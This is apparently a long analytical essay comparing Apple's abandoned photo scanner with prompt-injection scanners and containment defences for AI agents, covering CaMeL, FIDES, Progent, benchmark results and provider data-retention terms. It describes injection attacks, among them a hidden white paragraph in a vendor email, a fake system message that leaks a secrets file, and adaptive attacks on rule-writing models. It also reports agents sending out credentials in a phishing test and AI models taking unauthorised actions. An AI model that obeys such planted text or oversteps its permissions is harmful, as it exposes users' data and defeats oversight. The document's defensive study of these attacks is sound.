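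Finally, the scanner creates new points of attack. Someone could frame a journalist by sending pictures that trigger it. WhatsApp's default setting saves incoming photos to the phone's photo library, where a scanner might find them before the owner noticed. Criminals or foreign agencies could also bribe or hack the people who compile the list or send out updates. When China required a filter called Green Dam on new computers in 2009, a flaw in it let any website the user visited take over the machine.

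These premises do not all depend on one another. Evasion reduces the benefit of scanning, while the other premises concern its harms. Levy and Robinson answer the evasion objection well where the phone's owner wants the scan to work, as with grooming. They answer the repurposing objection less well, because software that protects its owner today can look for something else after an update.

### From scanners to agents

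Governments and companies had to persuade people to accept client-side scanning. Agents need similar access to private messages, but people install them voluntarily. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who took part in early discussions of *Bugs in our pockets*, explains his worry about this in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025).

Green points out that end-to-end encryption protects a message only until it reaches the recipient. If one member of a group chat turns on a service that uploads messages to an AI model, the others lose the privacy they expected, even though the encryption worked as designed. He expects this to become common because most phones cannot run powerful models and will have to send data to servers. He thinks Apple's Private Cloud Compute is much better than servers that employees can log into, but that it offers a vastly weaker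 guarantee than encryption.

He is more concerned about whom the agent works for. Britain and the European Union have debated laws that would require companies to scan private messages for several kinds of illegal content. Finding most of these kinds requires software that understands conversations, which companies have resisted building. An agent that can answer a user's email can already do this. The police could ask a person's agent whether their files contained hate speech or signs of tax evasion, instead of searching the files. Officials might call this private because no officer would read anything unless the agent answered yes.

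Green therefore thinks it matters who may question the model, and makes little difference whether the model runs on the phone or on sealed hardware in a data centre. His argument is a forecast about politics, and he offers no evidence that any government has questioned an agent in this way. The forecast applies to an agent whether or not a scanner checks what it reads.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues that to make plans with a user's friends, an agent has to read the user's Signal contacts and messages. She told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that such access "really nullifies our reason for being". According to TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, she expects an agent to need something like root permission, which means almost unlimited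 control of the device, and to send the data to a cloud server for processing. According to Slashdot's summary of her remarks at Davos in January 2026, she warned that data in an agent's context is at greater risk and that an attacker who hijacks the agent no longer has to break the encryption.

Tiwari and Whittaker, in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, compare the separation between apps and the operating system to the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many harmful substances in the blood out of the brain. Signal can encrypt messages between devices, but it relies on the operating system not to capture them when they appear on the screen. Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a visual record of what users do, could capture them. Signal responded by using a copy-protection feature to hide its messages from Recall. Tiwari and Whittaker call such workarounds unsustainable.

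In June 2026 Whittaker discussed a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that the company's Copilot could do people's Christmas shopping by following their family group chats. She said that would be "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. "Backdoor" usually means a hidden way in that someone has built on purpose, whereas here the user would give Copilot access, though the other people in the chat might never find out.

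Companies that put AI into messaging apps reply that users remain in control. According to Nolan, Meta says its assistant in WhatsApp and Messenger cannot read messages unless someone sends them to it. This answers part of Whittaker's objection, but it does not address an agent that can open the app itself, and any member of a chat can still decide to share its messages with the assistant.

Whittaker's argument also partly supports using scanners. She thinks the first attacks on encrypted messengers through agents will most likely use prompt injection, which scanners are designed to catch. But a scanner leaves the agent with the access she objects to.

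### Comparing the scans

The table compares Apple's plan with a scanner that runs on a provider's server and looks for planted instructions. The last column shows what changes when the agent reads encrypted messages on a phone.

| | Apple's plan | Injection scanner, ordinary mail and web pages | Injection scanner, encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could already read the material | The user, and Apple once it reached iCloud | The user, the provider and often the email company | Only the people in the chat, until the agent opened it |
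| Whom the scan protects | Abused children | The user | The user, and sometimes others in the chat |
| What it looks for | Copies of listed images | Any text or image that resembles an attack | The same |
| What follows a flag | Human review, a closed account and a report | A warning, a blocked page or a pause; sometimes a stored record | The same, but any stored text may come from a private chat |
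| How to opt out | Turn off iCloud Photos | Depends on the product | Keep the agent out of the app, if the phone allows it |
| Third parties | People in the photos | Senders who never agreed | Everyone else in the chat |

The comparison is weakest when it comes to whom the scan protects. Abelson and colleagues distinguish client-side scanning from antivirus software and ad blockers, which work for the device's owner. A scanner that stops a stranger's email from hijacking the user's agent is like antivirus software in this respect. The user has no reason to evade it, and a flag casts suspicion on the sender rather than the user. An attacker could still write harmless text that triggers the scanner, but the likely result is a blocked web page or an interrupted task rather than a police investigation.

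Spam filters are a closer precedent than Apple's plan. Email companies adopted filters based on machine learning in 2003, and these filters scan incoming mail even when no one suspects the recipient of wrongdoing. The vendor's email with the hidden white paragraph has probably passed through one before the agent opens it. Anyone who rejects a scanner just because it searches everyone's mail would have to reject spam filters too.

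Antivirus software shows that users can't rely on a protective purpose alone. Abelson and colleagues mention concerns that Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, might have a covert relationship with an intelligence service. Such software needs broad access to do its job, and whoever controls it can use that access for other purposes.

The provider can already read the vendor's email, so its scanner does not break any encryption, but that may not answer the critics' objection. In 2021, Apple could in principle read most photos in iCloud. It announced fully encrypted iCloud backups only in December 2022, as EFF notes. Critics still objected to Apple's scanner because it would sit on the user's phone and could later reach other files there. In his letter, Neuenschwander went further and objected to scanning privately stored material in the cloud.

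*Bugs in our pockets* treats a system as the user's own device if it is meant to be a private space, whatever hardware it runs on. An encrypted messenger meets this test, but a public blog does not, even if it runs on a computer at home. An agent working through someone's inbox seems closer to the messenger. The researchers accept that companies scan servers partly because customers use them to share material with others, but an agent's context normally serves one account. By this test, the provider cannot dismiss the comparison merely because it scans on its own computers.

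What an injection scanner looks for makes it riskier than Apple's software in one respect and less risky in another. It is riskier because it is easier to turn to new subjects. Apple's software could find only near copies of listed images, but an injection scanner has to judge text that nobody has seen before. If the scanner is a probe, the provider could fit new weights to examples of, say, political speech and run the new probe alongside the old one.

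However, researchers can legally publish planted instructions and test an open scanner such as Perplexity's on them, so the legal obstacle that made Apple's list impossible to check doesn't apply here. Providers still have a reason to keep their own scanners closed, since attackers could practise on a public copy. If they do, outsiders have to trust the provider's account of what its scanner looks for, much as they would have had to trust Apple's list.

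The consequences of a flag also differ. Apple's plan ended with a report to the authorities, whereas an injection scanner only has to withhold a page or stop an action. Abelson and colleagues say that their analysis holds no matter whom the system notifies. They are right about the risk of repurposing, because a provider could add reporting later, and that risk grows if the provider keeps the flagged text. But who is notified matters a great deal to someone whose harmless mail the scanner flags.

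Users could have avoided Apple's planned scanning by turning off iCloud Photos and kept using their phones, whereas Cowork's injection scanner is always on. A provider can reasonably answer that users who switch off a security check endanger themselves and the people whose data the agent holds. People can still refuse the agent, choose another company's product or run an open-weight model themselves. These options are realistic for an individual with time and technical skill, but less so for an employee whose company has already chosen the agent.

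Senders cannot choose whether the provider scans their messages. Someone who emails a doctor or a colleague may not know that an agent will read the message, let alone that a scanner will. If the provider stores a flagged message, the sender has no account through which to find or contest the record.

### When the agent reads encrypted messages on a phone

*AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, reports that WhatsApp, Apple and Samsung have already put AI assistants into encrypted messaging. If an agent on a phone opens a Signal chat and sends it to a model in the cloud, the provider can read messages that encryption had kept from every company. The provider would have this access even without a scanner, but if a scanner flags something in the chat, part of a private conversation could remain stored on the provider's server.

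*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI models are compatible with end-to-end encrypted services. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* explains the paper's position. A user who pastes messages into a chatbot does not strictly break end-to-end encryption, though doing so may breach a friend's trust. An app that does this for the user has to process the messages in a way that preserves the encryption, for example on the phone itself. Sealed hardware in a data centre, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, gives a weaker guarantee.

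Running both the agent and the scanner on the phone would meet this standard, since the messages would not leave the phone. But it would also literally be client-side scanning. Attackers would get a copy of the scanner to practise on, and a government could demand an update that changed what it looks for. More of the argument in *Bugs in our pockets* would therefore apply to it than to a scanner on a server, although it would still serve the phone's owner, as antivirus software does.

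Apple's warnings for children give some idea of how people judge such a scanner. The warnings also rely on a model that examines messages on the phone and reports nothing to Apple. EFF opposed them along with the photo scan, and Abelson and colleagues worried that the notices to parents could expose gay children who had not come out. Apple kept the warnings when it abandoned the photo scan, and Pitz quotes Neuenschwander as saying that they are now on by default for all child accounts. Apple evidently sees a larger difference than some of its critics do between a scan that warns the user and one that reports the user.

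Tiwari and Whittaker would rather let developers mark an app as sensitive, which would exclude agents by default, and let users decide app by app whether to make an exception. They also call for clear disclosure of what agents read and legal protection for researchers who look for weaknesses. They note that public pressure has worked before, when Microsoft redesigned Recall after security researchers and others protested.

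If agents were excluded by default, neither the agent nor its scanner would receive the messages, wherever they ran. The user would lose the agent's help with those conversations, but an injection hidden in a chat could not reach the agent. If one member of a group let their agent in, however, it could read what everyone else wrote.

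## The case for limiting what the agent can do instead

Excluding agents from sensitive apps limits what they read. Many security researchers would rather limit what an agent can do after it has read something, because they don't expect any detector to catch every attack. Anthropic calls this containment. Ordinary software enforces the limits, so they apply regardless of what the model outputs. An action classifier also checks the agent's actions, but it is a model too, so it can make mistakes.

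Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objects to detectors because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". An attacker who can try many versions of an email needs only one to get through. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, likewise describe content inspection as an arms race in which attackers respond to every detector with a new way around it.

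In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that parameterised queries, rather than better recognition of malicious input, defeated SQL injection. Language models have no equivalent fix, so Narisetty and colleagues want the control outside the model, at the point where an action takes effect.

The argument is strongest where one mistake is expensive. If an agent can pay invoices, a single missed injection may cost more money than the agent ever saved, whereas a missed injection in an agent that can only save drafts just spoils a draft.

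### The view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

David C, the centre's technical director who called language models inherently confusable, tells designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He recommends fixed safeguards on actions "rather than just attempting to prevent malicious content reaching the LLM". That wording leaves room for scanners, but he is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

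David C likes a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A vendor can't forward the user's mail, so an agent reading the vendor's email can't forward it either, and the agent is unable to follow the instruction in the hidden white paragraph. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

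The centre has since repeated the advice in more official forms. With agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, it co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), led by Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC. It suggests that organisations also consider lower-risk ways of handling repetitive work, such as dropping tasks of little value. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the centre published interim advice to use sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, reports that the centre told organisations not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain.

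### CaMeL on an email task

Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, a leading system of this kind, in 2025. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model that can act never reads anything a stranger wrote. Willison explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
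2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email but does not show it to the planning model.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email. It can't call any tools, and it has to return its answer in the form the program specifies, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an email.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one that the user's policies already trust, the interpreter sends the reminder. If not, it can ask the user.

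If the email contains the white paragraph, the quarantined model may well follow its instruction, but that model has no tool for forwarding anything, and the planning model never sees the instruction. The program fixed the steps of the task before any model read the email.

The paragraph could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that Willison's original design had no defence against this, and they used labels in CaMeL to address it. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain that each label records where a value came from and who may read it. The rules are small Python functions that receive the proposed tool call, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

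The record of who may read a value would also matter for the meeting requests. The quarantined model needs the user's calendar to propose a time, and the user may be the only person allowed to read that calendar. A reply that draws on the calendar inherits the restriction, so a suitable rule would stop the interpreter from sending the reply to the vendor without the user's approval.

The planning model writes its program before it sees any results, so it has to know in advance what form they will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks only after full descriptions of every tool's output were added. The paper presents this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

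Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

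### Microsoft's labels

FIDES, from Microsoft, also labels data but lets the planning model see more of it when necessary. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public or secret, in the simplest version). When the agent derives new data z from x and y, the label of z is

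ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ combines two labels by keeping the stricter of each kind. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted text is untrusted, and anything derived from public and secret text is secret. A confidentiality label can also list the permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Two rules use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. And it may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

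FIDES stores untrusted results under names, and the planning model uses those names in place of the content. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, the planning model passes the stored emails to a quarantined model and sends the summary on without reading it. The planning model can read an email if it has to, but all its later decisions then count as untrusted. It can also have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email is a meeting request. The answer carries only one bit, and a developer may decide that it is safe to give a stranger that much influence.

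FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when the rules were on. Without them, practical attacks got past every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the planning model was not enough to stop the attacks.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version for developers and gave an example in which the defence works without anyone recognising the attack. An agent sorts bug reports on a public website. One report includes a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent may follow the instruction and open the file. But the file is labelled private, so the software treats everything that follows as private too. Because the comment tool accepts only public material, the software blocks the comment or asks the user.

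### Progent's rules, and an independent test

Progent leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. For the meeting requests, the rules could let the agent read mail, read the calendar and save drafts, but not forward anything. A language model writes the rules and can widen them during the task, while ordinary software enforces them. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Progent doesn't track where data came from. Its designers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

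But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who knows about Progent could adapt. Narisetty and colleagues therefore wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, the model that writes the rules. They planted text that described the malicious action as a routine step somebody had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the permitted list. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both ran the agent and wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, combined each task with every injected goal, and ran the study three times.

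| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

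Progent cut the mean attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But completed tasks fell by about half in two of the three settings, and the agent made about fifteen times as many model calls per task. In the office setting, the small model didn't follow the injections even without a defence, so Progent prevented no attacks there and still halved the number of completed tasks.

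The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording, meant to fool the model writing the rules, also made the agent less likely to follow it. They tried only one such attack and no computer-optimised ones. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this approach, although they report its drawbacks frankly.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent attacker, a language model that rewrote each injection over six rounds using only its success rate as feedback. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, these injections succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. Across the main tests, Progent reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points when there was no attack. Much of the loss that Narisetty and colleagues measured may therefore be due to having a small model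 write the rules. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in *AutoDojo*, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

### Sandboxes, outgoing traffic and two failures at Anthropic

In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and it has no network access by default. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared. Users can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. The user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine, so an agent following an injected instruction can't reach them from inside it. Cowork also limits outgoing traffic to a list of approved addresses.

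A phishing exercise that Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026 shows what such limits are for. A researcher persuaded an employee by email to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary set-up instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a scanner looking for third-party instructions had nothing unusual to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

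Labels might not have stopped the phishing prompt either, because CaMeL and FIDES both trust what the user types. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that lets data leave if either the decision to send it came from trusted text or the recipients are allowed to read it. The phishing prompt would have met the first condition. A policy that required both would have blocked the transfer, provided someone had labelled the credentials as secret.

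Containment failed in the attack on Cowork because the attacker's account was at Anthropic's own address, which was on the approved list. Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but now says that approving an address gives the agent every function available there, including uploads to other people's accounts. The widely used isolation software worked as intended, and the weakness was in a traffic filter that Anthropic had written itself.

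Anthropic says its model-level defences had nothing anomalous to catch in either case. That is plainly true of the phishing exercise. In the Cowork attack, the upload looked like normal traffic, but the file contained hidden instructions, which content scanners are designed to detect.

### Tasks a contained agent cannot finish

The most serious objection is that containment makes agents less useful. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks in which the agent cannot know all the steps in advance. For example, it may have to follow an instruction on a shop's web page to log in before checking out. With the four models they examined most closely, undefended agents completed 10% to 60% of the tasks, agents using Progent completed 3% to 25%, and agents using CaMeL completed none. Some content scanners did almost as badly. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of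 replanning, so CaMeL's good results there are weak evidence of how well it handles open-ended work.

Some designers accept that a safer agent will be able to do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Such designs suit a company that wants an agent to file invoices but are a poor fit for a general assistant.

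Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Label-based defences complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than undefended agents, but those agents never stop for approval, whereas real products do stop before risky actions. If the user can approve any action the rules forbid, labels can reduce interruptions, because the software needs approval only for actions it can't show are safe. In their tests, basic labels cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. An agent that took the rules into account when planning cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

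One of their methods lets the user vouch for a text. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who endorses the vendor's email can't see the white paragraph in it, and the agent will then treat that paragraph as trusted. A scan just before the endorsement would be useful.

### Rules that somebody has to write

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain security policies. This worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud. Mistakes are also easy to overlook. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, if the developer forgets to label a tool, its data counts as trusted and public, so the protection disappears without warning. Progent spares people this work by having a model write and maintain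 the policies, but an attacker can try to fool the model.

Even correct rules can fail if the software doesn't track data fully. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL. When a program changes a variable because of a secret, such as a high bank balance, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. But if the program leaves the variable unchanged because the balance is high, CaMeL doesn't mark it, even though its value still depends on the balance. A later email that depends on the variable can then reveal that the balance is high.

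Garby and colleagues built a system without this gap and proved its security properties with the proof checker Lean. In AgentDojo's banking setting, an agent built on it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off. CaMeL completed half as many tasks with the checks on, so its figures are hard to interpret without the policy settings.

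CaMeL also judges each tool call separately, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring an agent to close or escalate every security incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the entire plan before it runs and sends the planning model an explanation if the plan breaks a rule. They also use a language model to translate requirements from plain English, which saves effort but makes the protection depend on the translation being correct.

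### Harm within the permitted actions

An attacker can do damage without making the agent do anything forbidden. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the agent has to take the amount and the recipient from the file, where somebody may have altered them. A system with labels will flag the recipient as untrusted, but it can only refuse or ask the user, who may approve out of habit. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for this approach to be tasks like this, in which untrusted text has to determine an action. One of their examples is adding an event to a calendar because an email asks for a meeting.

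CaMeL does not try to prevent harm done by text alone. The white paragraph could make the quarantined model draft a reply that accepts the vendor's price, or leave a competitor's offer out of a summary. A user may catch the bad reply by reading the draft before sending it, but the omission is much harder to notice because the user asked for a summary to avoid reading the emails.

### How much reading containment saves

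The label rules depend on where data came from and where it is going, not on its content. Progent checks the tool call and its arguments, and a traffic filter may need only the destination. A customer can run all of these on its own machines, and Microsoft distributes FIDES as software that developers build into their applications. For a narrow task with well-written rules, the provider therefore has little need to scan the user's mail to prevent unauthorised actions.

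In most designs the provider still receives the mail, because its model has to read it to do the task. CaMeL could avoid this. The company that runs the planning model sees only the user's request, and DeepMind's researchers suggest that the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's device. No provider would then read the emails, and a scanner on the planning model's server would have none to scan. But this works only if the quarantined model runs locally, and in Microsoft's sample code for FIDES it runs in the cloud.

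Containment can also involve inspection. In Claude Code and Cowork, the software that enforces the limits on files and networks can inspect what tools return before the model reads it. David C recommends logging enough to spot an attacker who is still refining an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output. Such a log could hold more private text than a scanner's list of flags. FIDES can keep a smaller record, containing only the labels and the decision for each tool call. Isolation can also prevent customers from monitoring the agent directly. Companies' own security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so their administrators have to rely on event logs they retrieve afterwards.

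General-purpose assistants gain the least from such limits. An agent that works through whatever it finds on a to-do list can't settle its plan in advance, and it has to take some instructions from text the user didn't write. Anthropic advises developers to build containment first, but it also keeps its scanners.

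## The case for scanning with limits on who sees the text and what is kept

A general assistant will probably need a scanner even when ordinary software limits what it can do. A third group of proposals keeps the scanner but removes what would make it useful for surveillance, mainly by preventing people from reading flagged text and by deleting records when the task ends. Neither human readers nor stored records help a classifier detect the paragraph of white text in the vendor's email when the agent opens it.

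This position has support inside the AI companies. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure for its models, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that safety does not require broad access to users' data. Tetali also argues that technical guarantees can be stronger and easier to audit than a company's policy. The available designs differ mostly in whom the user still has to trust.

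### A scanner on the customer's own machines

The surest way to keep a provider from learning anything through a scanner is to have someone else run it. A customer can download an open-weight detector, such as BrowseSafe, and run it between its mail tool and the model. The provider never learns what the detector flags. It also cannot change what the detector looks for, because the weights stay the same until the customer installs new ones.

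The customer still has to trust whoever trained the classifier. A dishonest developer could train it to ignore any text containing a secret phrase, and inspecting the weights would be unlikely to reveal this. The user also has to trust the customer. An office worker may worry more about their employer seeing the flags than about a distant AI company seeing them.

Critics object that attackers can download the same detector and practise on it. Suppose each rewording of the white paragraph has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n versions gets past is then

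1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 63% for 100 versions and more than 99% for 500. An attacker with a copy of the scanner can test all 500 privately and send only one that works. If the scanner is closed, the attacker would have to send many of the versions that fail to real inboxes or test accounts, where the provider might notice them.

A local detector is also harder to keep up to date. Its developer may publish better weights, but each customer has to notice, test and install them, whereas a provider can update its own scanner for everyone at once.

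Customers can reduce both problems. A company can train the detector further on its own mail and keep the result private, so that the public copy is only a rough guide for an attacker. It can also run the detector in addition to the provider's checks, which it often can't switch off. When Anthropic lets businesses use its newest models without retention, its real-time safety classifiers still apply to all their traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Those classifiers look for misuse, so the provider would still inspect the vendor's email even if the company scanned it locally for injections.

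### Scanning inside sealed hardware

Few individuals will install a detector. For them, sealed hardware offers a way to use a provider's servers without relying entirely on its promises. In confidential computing, the processor protects a program's memory so that even the operator of the machine can't read it. Remote attestation then lets a distant user check which program is inside:

1. When the server starts, its hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
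2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only that server can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute around checks like these. In 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute for AI features on phones. Both systems take a similar approach to Apple's.

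A provider could put an injection scanner inside such a server, but this would protect the user's privacy only if the agent's model ran there too. If the model ran on an ordinary server, the provider could read the vendor's email as soon as the scanner let it through.

The user would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could make a false server pass the check. The user would also depend on outside researchers to read the published software, because attestation proves which program a server runs, but not that the program is harmless.

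That gap matters most for a classifier. Nobody can tell from its weights whether it responds to planted instructions or to criticism of a government, so the critics are right that a sealed scanner can be given new targets. Publishing the weights would let researchers test the scanner, but it would also let attackers practice evading it. If the provider published only a fingerprint of the weights, users could confirm that everyone had the same scanner and see when it changed, but not what the new version looked for.

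Restricting where the verdict can go would be more effective. Researchers can read the ordinary code around the classifier. If that code passes the verdict only to the agent and cannot send it to the provider, a scanner with new targets could still censor what someone's agent reads, for example by withholding every page about a protest, but it couldn't give the provider a list of readers.

The restriction would last only until the next software update, and scanners need frequent updates because attackers change their methods. Researchers would have to examine each new version. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals as open problems. Appeals are hard because someone has to read a flagged email to find out whether the flag was a mistake, and the hardware is designed to stop anyone from reading it.

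### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

On ordinary servers, the limits on who can see the text and what is kept are promises that providers make in contracts and help pages. Most of these terms concern misuse by customers, but they show how long providers can keep a flag and the flagged text.

| Arrangement | Text by default | Text after a flag | Scores and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer plans | Stored | Up to 2 years | Scores up to 7 years |
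| Anthropic, zero retention | Not stored | Up to 2 years | Classifier results kept |
| OpenAI, standard API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | In the same logs as the text |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Not stored | Not stored, apart from images of suspected child abuse | OpenAI receives the type of activity |

Anthropic's zero retention is weaker than its name suggests. According to its API documentation, the company doesn't store prompts or answers after returning a response, but it may keep the text for up to two years if its "automated trust and safety systems" flag a session. The same exception applies to customers with special terms for medical data. The documentation doesn't specify whether an injection scanner is one of those systems. Even if it isn't, a misuse classifier could flag a session in which an agent obeys an injected instruction and starts forwarding confidential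 mail, because the agent would behave much like one controlled by a thief.

OpenAI's standard API logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention. OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after giving written notice. Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, it may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A second arrangement stores content encrypted and bars human review unless the law requires it.

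Providers can keep classifier scores after deleting the text they describe, for up to five more years on Anthropic's consumer plans. Even with zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its user safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. In 2024, it kept such scores for seven years across all its products. A score reveals much less than an email, but if it remains linked to an account, it can mark the user as someone whose conversation once looked dangerous. Nobody can check whether the classifier was right after the text is gone.

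### Why agents often fall outside zero retention

An agent on a long task needs to save its work between steps, and a service with zero retention can't save it. Anthropic therefore excludes Managed Agents, a service that hosts whole agent sessions and stores their transcripts until the customer deletes them, from zero retention. It also excludes the containers in which Claude runs code and the connector that links Claude to outside services through MCP, a common standard for tools. Zero-retention customers can still use these features, but each feature's own storage rules apply to the data from those requests.

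OpenAI's interface for hosted agents also stores the agent's state until the customer deletes it, and zero retention doesn't cover it. With either company, a customer can usually keep zero retention by running the mail tool on its own server and sending the results through the ordinary message interface.

Anthropic's strongest models are a further exception. *Covered Models* lists six that require at least 30 days' storage by default, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Eligible businesses can use the three Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but only for a limited time, and Anthropic can withdraw the option. For versions of Claude that Google manages on its cloud, Google rather than Anthropic handles the data, so the customer has to check Google's terms.

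Ordinary product records can also last for years. Anthropic's Compliance API gives organisations access to records of how their staff use Claude, including transcripts of Cowork sessions, which Anthropic stores for six years by default. An organisation can set a different period for sessions on its users' machines, and users can delete sessions that ran in the cloud. A transcript may well contain the vendor's email whether or not a scanner flagged it. For such a customer, a promise to keep no scanner records would do little for privacy by itself.

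### Monitoring logs that the customer holds

Customers resisted Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Microsoft restricted its own use of the models (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic announced ways to look for patterns of misuse across many requests without holding the text themselves.

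Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes how it works. Automated systems read the encrypted logs in the customer's cloud account and look for suspicious patterns. When they find one, they create an alert called a "Safety Case" for the customer's security staff to investigate. The alert contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic's staff can't review the conversations, and the company doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

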